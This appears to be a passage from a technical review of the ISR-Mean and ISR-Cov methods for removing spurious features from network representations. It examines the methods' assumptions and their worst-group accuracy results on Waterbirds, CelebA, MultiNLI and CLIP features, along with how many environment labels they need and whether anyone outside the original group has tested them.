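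Shrinking a feature has an effect only if the linear classifier is refit with a penalty on large weights. Without a penalty, the classifier can undo shrinking a feature to a tenth of its size by multiplying that feature's weight by ten, which gives the same predictions as before. Wang and colleagues use the software library scikit-learn, whose logistic regression penalizes the squared length of the weight vector by default. If a feature is multiplied by s, a weight of b must become b/s to give the same predictions, so its penalty grows by a factor of 1/s², or a hundred for s = 0.1.

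Even that may be too little. The default penalty is ½‖w‖², and the loss is a sum over all examples, each contributing a curvature of at most 1/4 for a feature with variance 1. With 4,795 training images, the penalty's curvature matches the loss's curvature only when s² is about 4/4,795, which means shrinking the feature to about 3% of its size. The loss has less curvature when the classifier is confident, so the penalty would then matter with somewhat less shrinking.

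Reusing the original classifier avoids this problem, since its weights can't adapt. In the small example with three environments, pooled ERM predicts the sign of 7x_1 + 6x_2 + 6x_3, and ISR-Mean identifies the second and third coordinates as spurious. Shrinking them to a tenth gives 7x_1 + 0.6x_2 + 0.6x_3. In the environment where both correlations reverse, the three options compare as follows:

| What the learner does | Accuracy with both features reversed |
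|---|---|
| Keep the ERM classifier and the original features | 23.9% |
| Shrink to a tenth, refit without a penalty | 23.9% |
| Shrink to a tenth, reuse the ERM classifier | 75.2% |
| Delete the two directions | 84.1% |

Deleting is best here because the estimated directions are exactly right. With network features they rarely will be, and a direction that is mostly background may also carry some information about the bird. Shrinking keeps part of that information but adds a setting that someone has to choose.

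### Two environments, and no guarantee

Wang and colleagues' main real-data tests, published in 2022, use three datasets with two environments each.

- *Waterbirds* combines photographs of birds with backgrounds from another collection. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the environment is the background, water or land. Of the 4,795 training images, only 56 show waterbirds on land.
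- *CelebA* consists of 162,000 training photographs of celebrities. The task is to tell blond hair from dark, and the environment is the person's gender. The smallest group is 1,387 blond men.
- *MultiNLI* consists of pairs of sentences. The task is to decide whether the second contradicts the first, follows from it or does neither. The environment is whether the pair contains a negation such as "never", which is common in contradictions.

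The groups are the combinations of label and environment, so there are four in Waterbirds and six in MultiNLI. In symbols, worst-group accuracy is

min over y and e of P(f(x) = y | label y, environment e).

A classifier that uses only the background would do well on most Waterbirds training images but get nearly every waterbird on land wrong. Worst-group accuracy would show this failure even when average accuracy is high.

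In the cow example, each country had its own mixture of grass and sand, but here the environment *is* the spurious attribute. Within the water environment, the background can't distinguish the two kinds of bird, because every picture shows water. The background becomes misleading only when the environments are pooled, because waterbirds are common in one and rare in the other. In the linear Gaussian model, by contrast, the spurious mean changes sign with the label inside every environment.

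This departure from the model doesn't stop ISR from finding spurious directions, since ISR looks at only one class. Other departures are more serious. ISR-Mean can find at most E − 1 directions, which is one here, so Wang and colleagues set d_s = 1 for all three datasets. They based this value on the number of environments, not on how many features the network uses for water, reeds, trees and rock. Theorem 1 would require the true d_s to be 1.

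For ISR-Cov, d_s is tuned. Theorem 2 assumes that d_s is known, that the variance changes in every spurious direction, and that data is unlimited, but the samples here are small. If waterbirds are the positive class, one of the two covariance matrices is computed from 56 images and has at most 55 nonzero eigenvalues. Without PCA, the estimated variance would be exactly zero in at least 1,993 of the 2,048 directions, whatever the true variance is.

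High dimensionality also adds error to the class means, though less than to the covariances. If every feature has standard deviation σ, the error in an average of 56 feature vectors has a length of about σ√(2048/56), or 6σ. After PCA reduces the features to 100 dimensions, it would be about 1.3σ. PCA therefore reduces estimation error, but it may discard an invariant feature that varies little in the training data.

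The procedures also assume that the mixing is invertible. A network trained by ERM might violate this by adding its evidence from the bird and from the background into one feature, which no linear method could then separate. The 2023 version cites work by Kirichenko and colleagues that gives some reason for optimism. They found that ERM networks do learn the relevant features, and that retraining only the last layer on a balanced validation set was enough to match or beat methods such as GroupDRO.

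MultiNLI has three labels, but both theorems cover only two. Wang and colleagues later developed ISR-Multiclass but did not return to MultiNLI with it.

So neither guarantee applies to any of the three datasets. But the test is also easier than the one the theorems address. The theorems cover environments the learner has never seen, while the test images in Waterbirds show the same two kinds of background as the training images, in different proportions. Suppose the background adds one vector to the features of every bird photographed on land and another to those of every bird on water, with some scatter around each. The class means then differ between environments only along the difference between those two vectors. Once ISR-Mean deletes that direction, any linear classifier on the remaining features gives waterbirds the same average score on land as on water. Deleting one direction is enough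 for this even if the background occupies fifty dimensions, but a picture of a bird in a desert could still mislead the classifier.

### Results on the three datasets

Wang and colleagues trained ten networks for each combination of dataset and training method, using the code and settings published with GroupDRO. They stopped each run at the epoch with the highest worst-group validation accuracy. Reweighting gives examples from rare groups more weight in the loss. The table shows the average worst-group test accuracy before and after ISR.

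| Dataset | Training method | Original classifier | ISR-Mean | ISR-Cov |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | ERM | 62.9% | 76.1% | 82.5% |
| Waterbirds | Reweighting | 87.7% | 88.0% | 88.7% |
| Waterbirds | GroupDRO | 90.8% | 90.4% | 91.0% |
| CelebA | ERM | 46.4% | 55.4% | 79.7% |
| CelebA | Reweighting | 84.4% | 90.1% | 88.8% |
| CelebA | GroupDRO | 88.2% | 91.0% | 90.4% |
| MultiNLI | ERM | 66.0% | 72.6% | 74.2% |
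| MultiNLI | Reweighting | 64.7% | 67.9% | 66.3% |
| MultiNLI | GroupDRO | 78.4% | 79.0% | 78.9% |

After ERM, both procedures help on every dataset, and ISR-Cov helps more than ISR-Mean. On Waterbirds, they also reduced the standard deviation across the ten ERM networks from 5.4 points to 1.1 with ISR-Mean and 0.6 with ISR-Cov. This suggests that the networks had learned similar features and differed mainly in how much their last layers relied on the background. On CelebA, the standard deviation instead rose from 2.4 points to 6.1 with ISR-Mean and 5.0 with ISR-Cov.

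The large worst-group gain on CelebA came with a drop in average accuracy from 95.1% to 90.1% under ISR-Cov, so Wang and colleagues' statement that average accuracy stays around the same level doesn't hold there. In the other cases, average accuracy fell by at most a little over one point, and on Waterbirds after ERM it rose from 86.7% to 87.9% with ISR-Mean and 90.5% with ISR-Cov. Gaining 33 points in the worst group is probably worth losing five points on average in most applications where people measure worst-group accuracy.

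After GroupDRO, the gains are under a point on Waterbirds and MultiNLI, and two to three points on CelebA. Small gains are expected because GroupDRO already pushes the classifier away from features that fail in the worst group. In one case, on Waterbirds, ISR-Mean lowered worst-group accuracy slightly, from 90.79% to 90.42%. The difference is smaller than the standard deviation between runs, so it isn't evidence of harm, but it does contradict the claim in the paper's introduction that ISR-Mean consistently increases worst-case accuracy, including for models trained with GroupDRO.

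The most important comparison for a practitioner is between the rows. On Waterbirds, reweighting alone reaches 87.7%, better than ERM followed by either form of ISR. Reweighting alone also does better on CelebA (84.4% against at most 79.7%), but not on MultiNLI. Anyone who can run ISR on the full training set already has the environment labels that reweighting needs. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) reports that balancing classes and groups, by reweighting or by discarding examples, performs as well as the best specialized methods and adds no hyperparameters.

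ISR's advantage is that it doesn't retrain the network. It takes only an eigendecomposition and a logistic regression, so it suits people who have a trained network and can't or don't want to train another. In that case, ISR should be compared with refitting the last layer on balanced groups, as Kirichenko and colleagues did. Neither paper compares ISR with their method on these three datasets.

### CLIP features, and a reversal

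A fourth test comes closer to that comparison. Wang and colleagues computed features for Waterbirds using the image encoder of CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained on images and their captions. They used the encoder, a vision transformer, without further training, and compared ISR with *linear probing*, which fits only a linear classifier on top of fixed features.

| Classifier training | Measure | Linear probing | ISR-Mean | ISR-Cov |
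|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | Worst group | 53.0% | 71.8% | 55.8% |
| ERM | Average | 76.4% | 90.3% | 76.8% |
| Reweighting | Worst group | 82.5% | 85.1% | 83.3% |
| Reweighting | Average | 87.4% | 88.2% | 88.1% |

Again, a reweighted linear classifier without ISR (82.5%) beats an unweighted one with it (71.8%), and here neither requires training the network. Adding ISR-Mean to reweighting still improves accuracy by 2.6 points. The standard deviations in this experiment are all below 0.4 points, but they reflect almost entirely randomness in the fitting, because there is only one CLIP network.

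On CLIP features, ISR-Mean beats ISR-Cov by 16 points, and ISR-Cov barely improves on linear probing. The ranking was the opposite for the ResNet-50 networks trained on Waterbirds with ERM, where ISR-Cov beat ISR-Mean by about six points.

What follows is conjecture, since Wang and colleagues report accuracies but not how much the means and covariances of the features change between environments. The CLIP result fits the way the environments are defined. In the cow example, the difference between grass and sand contributed a term proportional to p(1 − p) to a country's class covariance, where p was the share of grass backgrounds. In Waterbirds, each environment has only one kind of background, so p is 0 or 1 and the term vanishes in both. The difference between water and land then appears only in the class means. The covariances can differ only because land scenes vary in different ways or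 by different amounts than water scenes. If CLIP represents the background as a fairly separate feature, ISR-Mean should find it and ISR-Cov should mostly miss it.

The ResNet results are then the surprising ones. Training on the Waterbirds labels may have changed the feature covariances. For example, a network might pull the common waterbirds on water into a tight cluster and leave the 56 waterbirds on land scattered, because it had to fit them one by one. The class covariance of the waterbirds on land would then be larger in just the directions where the network relies on something other than the bird.

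ISR-Cov could also do better because it can shrink as many directions as tuning allows, while ISR-Mean can shrink only one. This would help if the trained network spreads the background over several directions. It can't account for the CLIP result, where the same freedom gained ISR-Cov very little. Training on the task also doesn't always favour ISR-Cov, since ISR-Mean is slightly ahead on CelebA after both reweighting and GroupDRO. Running both procedures with d_s = 1 on the same features would separate the effect of using means or covariances from the effect of the number of directions. Measuring the shifts in the class means and covariances on held-out images would also show whether the network's fit to its own training data is responsible.

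### How many environment labels it takes

GroupDRO requires an environment label for every training example, and these labels are often missing. Wang and colleagues therefore tested ISR on Waterbirds with labels for only a random part of the training set. They ran it ten times on each of the ten ERM networks.

With 10% of the labels, ISR-Mean reached 73.4% accuracy in the worst group, compared with 76.1% with all the labels and 62.9% for the original classifier. This is surprising if waterbirds are the positive class, because one of the two class means would then be an average of about six images. The difference between the backgrounds must be large relative to the noise, at least after PCA. ISR-Cov reached 80.9% with half the labels, only 1.6 points less than with all of them.

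However, the test understates how many labels the whole recipe uses. The hyperparameters come from the experiment with complete labels, and the networks come from the epoch with the highest worst-group validation accuracy, which requires environment labels for the validation set. Idrissi and colleagues found that group information matters much more for this kind of model selection than for training. A learner with labels for only a tenth of the data, validation set included, would have to choose the stopping epoch, d_s and s from very few examples of the rarest group, and the 73.4% doesn't measure how well that would work.

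### Who has tested it

The published results on network features all come from the group that developed ISR. Si's thesis, the 2022 paper, the multi-class and regression work in Balasubramaniam's master's thesis, and the 2023 paper share authors or a supervisor. The 2023 paper reprints the 2022 results on Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI instead of repeating the experiments. A search for independent uses or re-tests from 2024 to 2026 found none, but it did not cover every paper that cites ISR, so a comparison may exist inside work on another method. Wang and colleagues have released their code, which would make a re-test fairly easy.
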